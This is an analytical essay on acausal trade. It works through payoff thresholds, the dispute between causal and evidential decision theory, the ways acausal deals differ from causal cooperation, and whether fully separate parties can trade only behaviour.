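In the similarity example, *p* was 0.8 and *q* was 0.3. Giving yields 240 and keeping yields 190, so A gives. If *p* were 0.5 instead, giving would yield only 150, and A would keep. A's choice depends on the gap between *p* and *q*, not on how likely B is to give overall. At *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.8, B is very likely to give whatever A does, so A does better to keep.

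The links give the following values in their simplest forms.

| How B's choice depends on A's | *p* | *q* | *p* − *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance *s* that B reasons as A does; otherwise B gives with chance *r* | *s* + (1 − *s*)*r* | (1 − *s*)*r* | *s* |
| B runs A's program, with chance ε of giving at once | 1 | ε | 1 − ε |
| B gives only if it can prove that A gives, and always finds a proof when A does | 1 | 0 | 1 |
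| B forecasts A with accuracy *a* and gives only if it forecasts a gift | *a* | 1 − *a* | 2*a* − 1 |

The last row covers imperfect prediction by any method. A has reason to give only if B's forecasts are right more than two thirds of the time. If they are right half the time, they are no better than coin flips, and *p* − *q* is zero.

So far we have assumed that B exists. Suppose it exists with probability *e*, and that A's choice has no bearing on this. A gift to a partner who isn't there brings A nothing, so giving yields 300*ep* and keeping yields 100 + 300*eq*. The condition becomes

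*e*(*p* − *q*) > 1/3.

With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.3, the partner has to be more than two thirds likely to exist. At *e* = 0.7, giving yields 168 and keeping 163. At *e* = 0.6, the figures are 144 and 154, so A keeps. (If A can divide its units, doubt about the partner may reduce the size of the deal instead of ending it.)

If each unit is worth *k* times as much to the recipient as to the giver, instead of three times, the threshold is 1/*k*. If a partner had only a 1% chance of existing, and *p* and *q* stayed the same, trading with it would be worthwhile only if *k* were greater than 200.

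### The causal decision theorist's answer

A causal decision theorist can agree with every probability in this calculation and still conclude that A should keep its 100 units. On her theory, A's choice has no effect on B's, so A should use the same probability *r* for B's gift whichever option it is considering. Giving then yields 300*r* and keeping yields 100 + 300*r*, so keeping is better by 100 for every value of *r*. On this view, the gap between *p* and *q* shows only that A's choice is a clue to what B is like, and getting an encouraging clue is not a good reason to give up 100 units.

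Her opponents point out that with *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.3, parties who give still average 50 more than parties who keep. This is the same disagreement as the one over copies, and neither side can settle it by comparing winnings.

In 2014, the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a bet to try to avoid it. Bob has a proposition written on a slip of paper, and the player must choose between two bets. Bet 1 wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. The proposition is that the past state of the world was such as to cause the player to take Bet 2 now.

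Bet 1 pays more whether the proposition is true or false, and nothing the player does now can change the past. Ahmed argues that any proper causal theory must therefore recommend Bet 1. But taking Bet 1 looks plainly irrational, because a player who takes it can be very confident that the proposition is false and that she has lost $1, while one who takes Bet 2 can be equally confident of winning $1.

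Some philosophers have amended causal decision theory to deal with the bet. Others have questioned whether it is a genuine decision problem, since a player who thinks the past has already settled her choice may wonder what she is deciding. A defender of the causal theory might say that the player makes the proposition true by taking Bet 2, but the proposition is about the past, so this comes close to conceding the point. The case is harder to dismiss than the one about copies because it involves no second agent, so the player can't blame her loss on an ungenerous partner.

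In 2021 MacAskill and colleagues argued that someone unsure between the theories should weigh what is at stake under each, an argument they called the evidentialist's wager. With one partner, giving gains A 50 if the evidential theory is correct and loses 100 if the causal theory is, so A would have to be more than two thirds confident in the evidential theory to give. But if a thousand gifts, each worth 300 to A, depended on A's choice in the same way, the expected gain under the evidential theory would be 149,900, and confidence of less than 0.1% would be enough.

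The wager works only if gains under the two theories can be compared on a single scale. It also lets a theory that someone thinks is almost certainly false determine her decisions merely because the possible gains under it are larger, which many people find suspicious. The wager is more persuasive to those who give the evidential theory a fair chance of being correct, because for them it doesn't have to rely on such tiny probabilities.

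### Cheating at the last moment

Even someone who accepts non-causal reasons might wonder why A shouldn't plan to give, let B predict the gift, and then keep the units. B would already be committed, so A would end with 400 instead of 300.

The reply on LessWrong is that a sufficiently intelligent partner predicts the final choice, including any last-minute change of mind. If A would back out, B foresees this and keeps. The same answer applies to the other links. If a program proves in a sound system that it will give, it can't then keep, because the proof covers any code that would make it back out. And if B gives only because it reasons as A does, B will also think of cheating at the same point.

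This works only to the extent that B can foresee the reversal. Suppose B is certain to give to an honest partner and detects a planned reversal with probability *h*. Giving yields A 300. Cheating yields 400 if B misses the reversal and 100 if B detects it, or 100 + 300(1 − *h*) on average, so cheating pays if *h* is below one third. This is the earlier condition with *p* = 1 and *q* = 1 − *h*. The calculation is still correct, but the objection shows that *p* and *q* have to be conditional on what A finally does. Using A's sincere intentions instead would make a deal look safer than it is.

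Humans make poor partners for acausal trade because they are hard to predict and often surprise even themselves. An agent that could make its decision using a truly random event would also be unpredictable, though the randomness would not let it cheat reliably.

### Whether the prediction depends on the act

An online debate in March 2026 was about whether acausal trade is just ordinary trade with weak information. An essay described a student of history who discovers that a vanished civilisation wanted apples in particular places and would give to charity in return. She thinks a descendant of the civilisation probably survives and would send $50 to her favourite charity if she put an apple in the right spot. She may never meet the descendant or learn whether it paid, but leaving the apple still seems reasonable.

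One reader objected that the example gets some of its appeal from ordinary causation. The descendant will presumably check whether the apple is there, so the apple brings about the donation. Without that check, the student has only her belief that the descendant believes she will leave an apple. If the descendant's belief is already fixed, the charity gets its money whether she leaves one or not. The descendant's prediction therefore has to depend somehow on what she actually does.

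The objector is right about what a trade requires. Suppose B has decided from general statistics that parties such as A usually give, and so gives 80% of the time whatever A does. Then *p* and *q* are both 0.8. Giving yields A 240 and keeping yields A 340, so A should keep, even if B sincerely trusts it.

The essay answered that a suitable correlation is enough. If one party acts whenever the other does and not otherwise, they can trade whether or not anyone calls the relation causal. This identifies the right condition but doesn't explain how distant parties could meet it. A common answer is that B's forecast and A's act have the same source. If B knows A's code, the same facts lead B to predict a gift and A to give one. If A were not going to give, its code would be different, and so would B's forecast. No signal has to travel from A's act back to the forecast.

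It is less clear what happens when B doesn't have A's code. LessWrong suggests that it may be enough for each party to know that the other is a powerful optimiser with certain aims. B then asks which way of deciding would best serve A's aims, and predicts that A will decide that way. A asks itself the same question, so if both answer correctly, B's forecast matches what A does. But B has predicted an ideal agent with A's aims, so the forecast doesn't change if A departs from the ideal. A can learn about B's forecast from its own choice only while it is unsure what the ideal agent would do, because its choice is then also evidence about what that agent would do.

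As with simulation, the dependence has to work in both directions. If B knows nothing about A, it doesn't help for A to predict B better. Either B has to get better at predicting A, or the two have to be alike.

### Too many possible partners

Other participants in the same debate thought that talk of A and B hid the main problem. In a real case, A has no description of B and must infer from general principles which agents might exist and what they want. There are far more possibilities than even a superintelligence could model in detail. One critic suggested that civilisations which care about apples in a given spot might make up 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the total or less, and that perhaps half of those would want the spot kept clear.

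Because of the condition for existence, this would rule out a trade with any one of them. If *e* is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, then even with perfect prediction each unit would have to be worth more than 10¹⁰⁰ times as much to the recipient as to A, a ratio far higher than any plausible gift could reach.

A has less reason to act when possible partners want opposite things. Suppose one wants A to act and another wants it not to, and each might make a gift worth 300 to A. After allowing for the chance that each partner exists, acting makes the first partner's gift 50 percentage points more likely and the second's 10 points less likely. A's expected gain is 300 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 120, which is more than the 100 it gives up. If acting instead makes the second gift 20 points less likely, the expected gain falls to 90 and A should keep the 100. If the two changes in probability are equal, they cancel out and A has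 no acausal reason to act.

Another participant compared this to the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the possible reward is so large. The objection is that other possible gods might punish the same belief. Similarly, someone who recommends a particular acausal partner may be leaving out its rivals.

One reply, recommended on LessWrong, is to weight each possible partner by its probability. Critch thinks it more efficient to ask what the "acausal economy" as a whole would value and then produce that, so that many partners reward the same act. He also argues that agreement on norms matters more than trade. The reviewer doubts much of his argument but agrees that looking at the whole economy is probably useful.

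Pooling partners in this way means that A doesn't have to find one particular civilisation, and many small chances can add up. But it works only if the partners' wishes have something in common. There is no reason to expect this for placing apples, and the wishes for and against it may largely cancel. Pooling is more promising for something that agents with many different aims would find useful, because fewer of them would want the opposite.

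Even then, A has only a very limited sample from which to guess what the others want. The reviewer imagines that most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for reasons nobody on Earth has discovered. People here would then be breaking a widespread rule with no way of knowing it.

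## How acausal trade differs from causal cooperation

If A and B could contact each other, they could address most of these doubts in ordinary ways. A could ask B what it wants, and if B broke its word, A could stop dealing with it or warn others. Causal cooperation relies on this kind of contact, including communication, delivery, observation, reputation and punishment.

According to *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, traders normally interact at two points, first to learn each other's demands and later to check that each has kept its side of the deal. People sometimes trade without one of these interactions, so the essay concludes that trading without either is less strange than it sounds. But contact also serves other purposes, and acausal trade has substitutes for only some of them.

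| Job | Causal cooperation | Acausal trade |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a partner | Search, advertising, introductions | Reasoning about who probably exists |
| Settling terms | Offers and counter-offers | Each party works out the terms alone |
| Delivering | Shipping, payment, work done for the other party | Nothing |
| Checking performance | Inspection, receipts, other people's reports | Nothing afterwards, only a forecast or inference |
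| Deterring default | Lost business, a bad name, legal penalties | The dependence between the two choices |

### Finding a partner and settling terms

In causal trade, a trader can deal with the first suitable stranger she meets, however unusual that stranger is. In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the parties never meet, so each has to estimate how common each kind of partner is.

Treutlein's model shows how much depends on that judgement. Suppose a large world contains many parties, some with A's aims and the rest with B's. Each has 100 units, on the same terms as before. A is certain that everyone will choose as it does, and it values the same things wherever they happen. If everyone gives, A's aims gain 300 from each party of B's kind and lose 100 from each party of A's kind. The deal therefore serves A's aims only if B's kind make up more than a quarter of the total. If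 they made up 20%, A's aims would gain an average of 60 per party but lose 80.

The parties also need to settle on terms. Negotiators show what they will accept through their offers, but distant parties never bargain. Treutlein suggests that they might use a solution from bargaining theory as a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without communicating because it stands out. His main candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. If A and B both give everything, each gains 200, and the product is 40,000. If A always gives and B gives half the time, the gains are 50 and 250, and the product is 12,500. The Nash solution therefore favours the even arrangement, which the results on program equilibrium could not single out.

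It is less clear what the parties would get without a deal. Suppose A would have spent 50 of its units on B's aims anyway. Without a deal, A would get 50 and B would get 250. From that baseline, the Nash solution has A give everything and B give only about 83 units, which leaves A with 250 and B with about 317. A gets worse terms because it would have been generous anyway. If A assumes that both would otherwise have kept everything, it will expect 300 and never learn that it got 250. Parties who negotiated directly would at least find out that they had assumed different baselines.

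Oesterheld proposes that everyone should maximise the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' utilities. Treutlein agrees that the parties need a common sum to get the full gains from trade, but warns that choosing the weights by a general rule can leave somebody worse off than with no deal. Suppose B's units were worth only half a unit of utility each to A, and both parties' utilities had equal weight. The sum would be largest if A gave everything and B kept everything, leaving A with nothing and B with 400. Yet both would gain if A gave 40 units and B gave all 100, since A would then have 110 and B 120. If A could negotiate, it would reject the first arrangement and propose the second. Without contact, A can only work out which terms B is likely to be following, and stay out of the deal if they are bad.

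Larger groups make this harder. Treutlein shows that under the Nash solution, some members may do better by leaving the general deal and cooperating among themselves. People in contact can form such a group openly, but distant parties each have to guess which group the others think they belong to.

One reader of *Who's afraid of acausal trades* suggests letting a contract settle the terms. The contract would be a computation that determines what each signatory should do, given who has signed, and each signatory would let it influence their conduct. The parties might then not need to foresee every detail of the deal, but they would still have to choose the same contract without consulting each other.

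### Delivering and checking

In ordinary trade, a seller ships goods or does work where the buyer can use it. In acausal trade between fully separate parties, neither can deliver anything to the other. A uses its resources in its own region, and B benefits only if B cares about what happens there. Nothing can get lost on the way, but B also receives nothing that it can use, store or sell. Whether an arrangement without delivery counts as trade is a separate dispute.

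Acausal trade also has no substitute for inspecting whether a partner complies. In the online discussion *Acausal trade confuses me. Is the following right?*, one participant imagines an agent that wants a universe full of smiles and another that wants one full of paperclips. They are too far apart for either to confirm that the other exists, and he doubts that they have any reason to think themselves similar enough to cooperate. They might have some way to verify compliance, but he thinks calling their reasoning acausal would then be misleading.

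B's ability to check A's conduct gives A an ordinary causal reason to do its part only if B can respond, for example by withholding something when A defaults. If B learned what A had done only when it was too late to respond, A's case for giving would still depend entirely on the link between their choices.

The lack of checking also makes it hard to estimate *p*, the chance that B gives if A gives, and *q*, the chance that B gives if A keeps. A merchant who has dealt with a hundred customers can count how many paid. Nobody can compile a similar record for fully separate partners, so any estimate has to come from theory or from the behaviour of agents nearby.

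### Two thresholds of one third

The best-studied deterrent to breaking a deal is the prospect of future dealings. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* explains that the possibility of retaliation can make cooperation stable.

Suppose A and B can observe each other, and each receives a fresh 100 units every round. After each round there is a probability *d* that they will play another. Each gives until somebody defaults, and then neither ever gives again. A party that always gives gets 300 a round, or 300/(1 − *d*) on average over the whole game. A party that defaults at once gets 400 in that round and 100 in each later one. Giving is therefore stable when

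300/(1 − *d*) ≥ 400 + 100*d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 300 ≥ 400 − 300*d*, so *d* must be at least 1/3. At *d* = 0.5, giving yields 600 and defaulting yields 500. At *d* = 0.2, giving yields 375 and defaulting yields 425, so each party does better by defaulting.

The same threshold applies to the acausal deal, where giving is worthwhile if *p* − *q*, the dependence between the choices, is more than 1/3. In both cases, the threshold is the cost of a gift divided by its benefit, or 100/300, but in the repeated game it applies to the chance of meeting again, which has to be at least 1/3.

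Reputation works similarly. *Dynamic utility*, an article on the evolution of cooperation, gives a payoff table in which a defaulter gets nothing from a partner who knows its record. In the running example, a defaulter gets 100 if its partner knows its record and 400 if not, while someone who gives gets 300 from a partner who also gives. Defaulting therefore yields more on average unless the chance that the partner knows is at least one third.

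Biologists have also found a condition for cooperation that has the same form as the one for A and B when similarity links their choices. Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, studied a population in which some encounters are between individuals with the same strategy and the rest are random. Cooperation can resist invasion by defectors if the share of like-with-like encounters exceeds the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit. This is Hamilton's rule, which biologists usually state in terms of genetic relatedness, but it also holds for individuals who are not relatives.

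The model also covers individuals who sometimes know a partner's strategy and refuse to help known defectors. Suppose 20% of encounters are between like individuals, and a player has a 20% chance of knowing its partner's strategy. Neither figure alone reaches the one third needed for stable cooperation. But a lone defector among cooperators receives help in only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of its encounters, while a cooperator always receives it. The difference of 36 percentage points exceeds one third, so cooperation is stable. Parties that are separate only in the weak sense might likewise have two reasons to cooperate, neither sufficient alone.

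Although the thresholds match, acausal dependence could start cooperation, while the prospect of future meetings could only maintain it. In the repeated game, both giving and keeping are stable at *d* = 0.9. If B never gives, A loses 100 by trying to cooperate, so two parties that start out keeping may continue forever. Ale and colleagues find the same when cooperators rely only on knowledge of their partners: those who withhold help from known defectors can persist once established, but they can't invade a population of defectors. Cooperators can invade when enough encounters are between like individuals. Similarly, an evidential agent whose choice is closely enough linked to its partner's has reason to give even if it expects most unrelated parties to keep.

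This doesn't persuade a causal decision theorist, though she rejects only the acausal version. She can accept the biology, since natural selection favours whichever strategy leaves more offspring, and no organism has to treat its likeness to others as a reason to cooperate. She can also give when the game is repeated, because defaulting would cause her partner to stop giving.

The exact match also depends on the example's payoffs, in which a gift is worth 300 whatever its recipient does. In Hofstadter's dollar game, a partner's cooperation is worth $3 to a cooperator and $4 to a defector. Cooperation in the repeated game then requires *d* to be at least one half. In the acausal version, cooperation is the better choice when 3*p* > 1 + 4*q*, so *p* must exceed *q* by more than one third if *q* is zero, and by more than one half if *p* is 1.

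### No last mover

Many ordinary exchanges happen in sequence, which tempts whoever goes second to default. If A gives first and B sees it, B can get 400 by keeping or 300 by giving. A expects B to keep, so A keeps too, and both end with 100. People in contact can prevent this in several ways. B could leave a deposit worth 150 with a third party and lose it by defaulting, which would reduce B's return from defaulting to 250, less than the 300 from giving. A court that imposed a penalty of 250 in 60% of defaults would reduce that return by the same amount on average.

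When two parties are fully separate, neither can exploit the order in which they act. According to the theory of relativity, if two events are too far apart for light to pass between them, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which came first. Cosmologists could still date both events from the Big Bang, but B couldn't wait for A to perform and then default, because no news of A's conduct ever reaches B.

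This removes one opportunity to cheat, but cheating can still be attractive. None of Hofstadter's friends moved last either, and most of them defected. In a repeated game, players who know which round is last have no reason to cooperate in it, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. To a causal decision theorist, every round of an acausal deal between fully separate parties is like that last round, because neither party can ever retaliate.

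Without a shared sequence of events, the parties can't renegotiate either. If an accident destroys half of A's units, A can't tell B or ask for easier terms. The deal has to cover the accident from the start, and B has to have allowed for it. Treutlein sets this difficulty aside by modelling ECL as a single decision. He assumes that the parties can commit to a compromise, or that they will never learn enough about their circumstances to want to change it.

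A party also can't build a reputation with a partner that never observes it, or learn that the deal has failed. In the repeated game, a party that gives to a partner who keeps loses 100, sees this and stops. If A makes the same mistake with a distant partner for fifty rounds, it loses 5,000 and has no more evidence of the failure than when it started. A can still change its policy if it finds a flaw in its reasoning about B, but it can't discover the flaw from B's behaviour.

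If only one side could observe the other, there would again be a last mover. Suppose people on Earth detected an early civilisation that they could never reach, and saw that it had spent its resources on human aims. They could then keep their own resources and get 400, or give and get 300. An ordinary evidential agent would keep them, because it has already seen what the civilisation did. An updateless agent might still give. The civilisation would have had an acausal reason to help only if it expected people to return the favour.

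### Whether ordinary trade is partly acausal

Some participants in online discussions argue that this comparison exaggerates the difference, because ordinary trade already contains an acausal element. Someone puts a coin in a vending machine because she predicts that it will release a drink, and the owner installed the machine because he predicted that people would pay. On this view, ordinary trade is acausal trade with communication allowed, and complete separation is an extreme case. One proponent thought that only a self-executing contract might be fully causal, provided that both parties had read its code and checked each other's funds, but was unsure about this.

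*Who's afraid of acausal trades* takes a similar position. It treats every trade as a bet, because there is always uncertainty about whether the other side will perform, and the price depends on how confident the parties are. It adds, quoting the language model Claude 4.6, that "causal" trades are simply those in which the information signal happens to be strong.

The reply is that predicting a party one can affect and observe is ordinary causal reasoning. Causal decision theory also requires predictions, since ranking acts by their effects means forecasting those effects. One critic of the essay thinks it misidentifies the core of trade, which he takes to be that one party's act causes the other to do something in return that it would not otherwise have done. He thinks the essay's examples fit this description, so they are just trades made with little information, which are not very controversial.

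The vending machine example shows that each view is partly right. Suppose the buyer values the drink at $3, the price is $1 and the machine works 95% of the time. Paying raises her chance of a drink from zero to 95%, so she gains $1.85 on average. The purchase meets the same condition as an acausal deal, because *p* − *q* (0.95) is greater than the cost divided by the benefit (one third). Those who see a continuum are therefore right that one calculation covers both cases, and that trust and prediction matter in both. But paying raises the buyer's chance of a drink because her coin operates the machine, so a causal decision theorist would also pay. The same theorist would refuse A's deal with B even if *p* − *q* were just as large, so the strength of the signal can't be the whole difference.

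The owner's side of the exchange is closer to acausal trade. He stocked the vending machine before the buyer arrived, so her choice did not cause him to stock it. If his forecast depended on how people like her decide, it is linked to her choice in some way. That link is probably weak, because he relied mostly on past sales, which other buyers caused. She also doesn't need the link as a reason to pay, since the machine releases nothing without a coin.

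An unattended farm stall illustrates the acausal element. The farmer leaves eggs beside an open money box because he expects passers-by to pay. A traveller who will never return could take the eggs without paying, and nobody would know who did it. Her payment can't cause the eggs to be there. But if the farmer's forecast reflects how people like her reason, she may see a connection between being someone who pays and finding eggs on the stall. Her choice then has an acausal link to his, although the eggs and money change hands in the ordinary way. Most people would explain her payment by honesty or habit, so the example doesn't show that acausal reasoning is common.

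Another participant goes further and treats physical causation as one kind of a broader relation, dependence. A pocket calculator's display, for example, depends on the facts of arithmetic. He thinks the word "acausal" is wrong because it defines the general idea by excluding causation, its most familiar case. That may be a good reason to change the vocabulary, but fully separate parties still could not deliver goods, inspect each other's work or penalise default, because those require physical causation.

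## The argument that only behaviour can be traded

Fully separate parties cannot deliver anything to each other, so it may seem that they can trade only behaviour. The argument for this has six steps.

1. The parties to an acausal trade cannot causally affect each other.
2. If two parties share a resource, one party's use of it changes what is left for the other.
3. That change is a causal effect of one party on the other.
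4. So the parties to an acausal trade share no resource.
5. For the same reason, they cannot transfer anything to each other.
6. So each party can offer only its own conduct.

No published source seems to give the argument in this form, so it is a reconstruction. Some sources come close to its last step. LessWrong describes agents who each predict what the other wants and do it. Critch's *Acausal normalcy* describes two civilisations agreeing on what to do with their "local causal environments". Neither says that resources cannot be traded.

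### What the first premise assumes

Premise 1 is true only if "acausal" means that the parties are fully separate. A copy in the next room can still affect the player after both have chosen. Some definitions exclude such cases. For example, the entry on the EA Forum (2020), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, includes the premise in its definition. It currently describes agents who benefit each other "despite being unable to causally affect or communicate with each other". In March 2021 an editor added text to distinguish acausal trade from causal trade, noting that causal traders may also predict each other's decisions well.

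Under LessWrong's looser definition, the agents only "might" have no way of affecting each other, and they may be separate merely because neither knows where the other is. Such agents could be drawing water from the same river. If both decide how much to take before the level changes, neither choice affects the other, and any deal between them could be based on prediction alone. But the water is a shared resource, so whatever one takes leaves less for the other.

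The stricter definition makes premise 1 true, but step 4 is then little more than a statement about how the word is used. Under the looser definition, the argument fails at premise 1.

### Sharing a stock

Premise 2 is true of anything that runs down with use. If a tank holds 100 litres and B takes 30, A can have at most 70. But it is not true of everything people trade. *The Metaphysics of Economic Exchanges* (Massin and Tieffenbach, 2017) discusses goods that one person can have without leaving any less for others. Its main example is knowledge. Another is chickenpox, which a child gives a friend in return for a doll and still has afterwards.

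Even fully separate parties can share something of this kind. Suppose two civilisations are 50 billion light years apart and both see an ancient supernova in a galaxy halfway between them. On Ord's figures, its light can reach both, but neither can now affect the galaxy or the other civilisation. They could use some feature of the explosion as a shared coin toss to choose between two equally good deals. Observing the supernova doesn't use anything up, so sharing it gives neither civilisation any influence over the other. Step 4 must therefore be limited to stocks that run down with use.

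For those stocks, premise 3 is hard to deny, because A could have had all 100 litres if B hadn't taken 30. Step 4 then follows, but steps 1 to 4 don't rule out a deal over a resource that isn't shared. For example, B may want a moon in A's region left alone while A wants to mine it. The moon isn't shared, because only A can reach it, but the two have competing claims over its use, which a deal could settle.

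A more basic weakness is that the first four steps do not show that resources can't be traded, so the case against trading them depends entirely on step 5. Most ordinary trade is in things that the parties do not share. In Massin and Tieffenbach's example, Julie sells her bike to Paul, and the bike has to be hers and the money his before they can exchange them. If A and B could ship their units to each other, the lack of a common stock would not stop them trading.

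### What cannot pass between separate parties

Under Massin and Tieffenbach's definition, a thing is transferred from one party to another if it belongs exclusively to the first party at one time and exclusively to the second at a later time. In economic exchange, "belongs to" means "is owned by".

Step 5 is correct if a transfer means a change of control. Ownership can change without anything moving, as when someone inherits a house abroad, so perhaps A could declare that 50 of its units now belong to B. Someone might call this a transfer of ownership, but A would still control the units. B could never use, lend, sell or defend them, and would never learn of the declaration. B's ownership would consist entirely in how A treated the units, and A could equally spend them as B wished under a deal about its own conduct.

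But many exchanges don't involve a transfer on both sides. Massin and Tieffenbach make this point against what they take to be the standard view among economists, that an exchange is a pair of transfers of goods in which each party prefers the other's good to its own. When Julie gives Paul a cycling lesson, for example, she does not own a lesson that later belongs to him, because the lesson exists only while she is giving it. They therefore distinguish several ways of providing something, and the first four examples below are theirs.

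| What one party provides | Example | Possible between fully separate parties? |
|---|---|---|
| A good that changes hands | Julie's bike | No |
| Something passed on without being lost | Julie's knowledge of logic | No, because no message can arrive |
| A service to someone present | Paul plays the violin to Julie | No, because she cannot hear him |
| A right that the giver never held | Paul lets Julie revoke a promise she made to him | Doubtful, because he would normally have to tell her |
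| An act on behalf of someone absent | Tending a grave for a relative abroad | Yes |

"Only behaviour can be traded" therefore overstates how far behaviour can be traded and understates how far resources can. Most services need contact, just as goods do. Econlib reproduces the economist William Stanley Jevons's story of Mademoiselle Zélie, a Paris singer who gave a concert in the Society Islands. Her fee, a third of the takings, was paid in pigs, turkeys, chickens, coconuts and fruit. If she and her audience had been in separate regions, they could not have heard her sing or sent her the livestock, because a performance has to reach the other party just as a payment in goods does.

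Knowledge is a less clear-cut case. If A can simulate B in enough detail, A might learn the solution to a problem by watching the simulated B solve it. B could even choose which problems to work on with such observers in mind. Nothing would travel between them, since A's own computer would produce the answer. But A would end up knowing what B knows, partly because of how B is disposed to act, and that is as close as fully separate parties could come to delivering something to each other.

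### Conduct that uses resources

Step 6 depends on what counts as conduct. If a party's conduct includes how it uses the resources in its own region, the step follows, because A can't hand anything over and can only offer to do something where it is. But spending 100 units on B's aims is then a form of conduct, so "behaviour, not resources" is a false contrast.

If behaviour means only acts that use no resources, the step doesn't follow, because the premises don't stop A from offering to spend its units. Very little behaviour would qualify anyway, since even a calculation takes time and energy. In LessWrong's example, an agent that values time is in a universe with plenty of space, and it runs the program of an agent that values space. Running the program is behaviour that uses up space. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* thinks that what he should do for distant agents depends partly on "the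 resources I have causally at my disposal".

A defender of the slogan could reply that it concerns only what one party gets from the other. A family that pays a church to light a candle every evening buys a service and never receives any candles. That description is fair and fits A and B quite well. But the church has to charge for the wax, and the service stops when the candles run out. Even if the parties trade only behaviour, the resources that behaviour consumes limit how much each can offer and on what terms.

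### Goods as a special case of actions

Massin and Tieffenbach go further and hold that people fundamentally exchange actions, even when they buy and sell goods. When Julie sells Paul her bike, they exchange two acts: her transfer of the bike and his transfer of the money. An exchange of transfers is also an exchange of goods only if each person wants the transfers because they prefer the other's good to their own. Two children who swap toys back and forth for fun exchange transfers but not goods, because neither prefers the other's toy. So every exchange of goods is an exchange of actions, but some exchanges of actions, such as a logic lesson in return for violin music, are not exchanges of goods.

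On this theory, people at a market stall also trade only actions. A and B differ because the actions open to them do not include transfers.

The theory still gives the slogan some support. Massin and Tieffenbach identify what is being exchanged by looking at the parties' preferences. A and B both prefer that both give their units rather than that both keep them. A does not prefer B's 100 units to its own, since it could never use them. People who exchange services also have converging preferences of this kind, whereas people who swap goods rank the goods in opposite orders. By this test, the deal between A and B is more like the lesson for the music than the sale of the bike, because each wants the other to do something with its units and neither wants the units themselves.

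This conclusion depends on the theory, and many economists instead treat services as intangible goods. Murray Rothbard, in an encyclopaedia entry that Econlib quotes, counts both "tangible commodities" and "nontangible services" as economic goods that people exchange. On this usage, behaviour done for somebody else is a good, and "only behaviour can be traded" means that fully separate parties can trade only intangible goods. Massin and Tieffenbach have a strong case against this usage, since nobody can own or store a violin performance as they can a violin. But the choice of usage doesn't change what A and B can do for each other.

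### Offers that nobody hears

Acausal deals fit less well with the rest of Massin and Tieffenbach's theory, which requires offers and acceptances. In outline, two people exchange actions when the following conditions hold.

1. Each prefers that both of them act rather than that neither does.
2. One of them believes that promising to act if the other acts is a way to get the other to act.
3. She therefore makes that promise, which is her offer.
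4. The other accepts because of his preference, and he does so simply by acting.
5. His act makes her promise binding, and she acts in turn.

A and B meet the first condition. Their preferences also match the fuller ranking that Massin and Tieffenbach regard as typical of exchange. Each person would most like to receive without giving (worth 400 in the running example), followed by both acting (300), neither acting (100), and giving without receiving (0). A prisoner's dilemma has the same order of payoffs, so ordinary exchangers face the same temptation as A and B. Promises are one thing that helps them overcome it.

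The other conditions fail if we take them literally. On this account, a promise is a social act that the other person has to hear and understand, and B will never hear anything from A.

Perhaps a predicted offer could count instead. Massin and Tieffenbach accept that an offer can be tacit, like a price tag. If B has A's code and proves that A will give if B does, B knows everything it would have learned from a spoken offer. Acceptance is even easier, because B accepts by giving and doesn't need to send a reply.

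But a shopkeeper puts up a price tag for customers to see, whereas A's disposition to give is not addressed to anybody. Massin and Tieffenbach treat intending, unlike promising, as something a person does alone. If B merely works out what A intends, A has promised nothing, so B has no claim against A if A keeps its units.

Making predicted offers binding would not be enough either. Suppose that A has in effect promised to give if B gives, and B has promised to give if A gives. If both keep their units, neither has broken its promise, because neither condition was met. In ordinary exchange, one party goes first, which triggers the other's obligation, but fully separate parties can't take turns. Programs that cooperate by proof avoid this deadlock because each can prove in advance that the other will cooperate. The promises therefore can't secure the exchange without a suitable link between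 the parties' decisions.

Massin and Tieffenbach include offers because offers explain three things: why anyone would act to get something from somebody else, why each act is done in return for the other, and why the parties come to owe each other anything. Acausal dependence can explain the first for an evidential agent. It can also explain the second in reciprocal trade, where each party gives only because it predicts that the other would, but not in ECL, where an agent's help isn't a return for anything its particular beneficiaries do. Neither kind of deal explains why a party that kept its units would have wronged the other.

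They do not count an interaction as an exchange if it lacks either this give-and-take or claims and obligations. On their theory, then, acausal trade is probably not economic exchange, even though it consists of the kinds of acts that people do exchange.

Offers also let people trade without understanding each other. Massin and Tieffenbach point out that an agent with no idea of what others think could learn that certain offers get results, and keep making them. A shopper doesn't need to know why the shopkeeper wants her money. But A can't learn from which offers succeed, so it can find out what B would accept only by working out what B wants and how B decides.

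### Whether it deserves the name

Some defenders of acausal trade use "trade" more loosely. One participant in an online discussion says that two parties have traded if each gives the other something and both end up better off. Under that definition A and B trade, but only if spending units on someone's aims counts as giving them something.

The critic in the vending machine debate would disagree. His view is similar to an account of exchange in legal theory, discussed by Lewinsohn in the *Yale Law Journal*, on which each party performs a service as a means of bringing about the other's. A and B fail this test because neither gift causes the other, even if an evidential agent takes its own gift as a sign that the other party gives.

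Lewinsohn rejects that account and proposes one based on payment, in which two performances are an exchange if each party regards them as settling the debts they create. Distant parties may find this condition easier to satisfy, since A and B could each regard their own gift as payment for the other's without either causing the other to act. It would still be odd to speak of a debt to someone who can never claim it, and agents practising ECL may not think of their help as payment. But the proposal shows that the causal requirement comes from a contested theory of exchange, so the requirement can't settle the matter by itself.

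One reader of a post on trade between universes raised a different objection, that division of labour depends on moving goods to where people want them. He did not see how he would benefit from things made in a universe that could not send them. The author agreed that the idea depends on people caring about what exists elsewhere. One argument on LessWrong is that such concern is common. People are upset by the suffering of those who died long ago, and by a report that someone has destroyed an ancient artefact in a distant country, even when other reports say the artefact never existed.

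These examples show that people have preferences about things they will never encounter, but not that someone is better off when such a preference is satisfied without her knowledge. If A's utility measures how well its aims are met, then B's gift is worth 300 to A by definition. If it measures how A's own life goes, the gift may be worth nothing, in which case A has no reason to trade.

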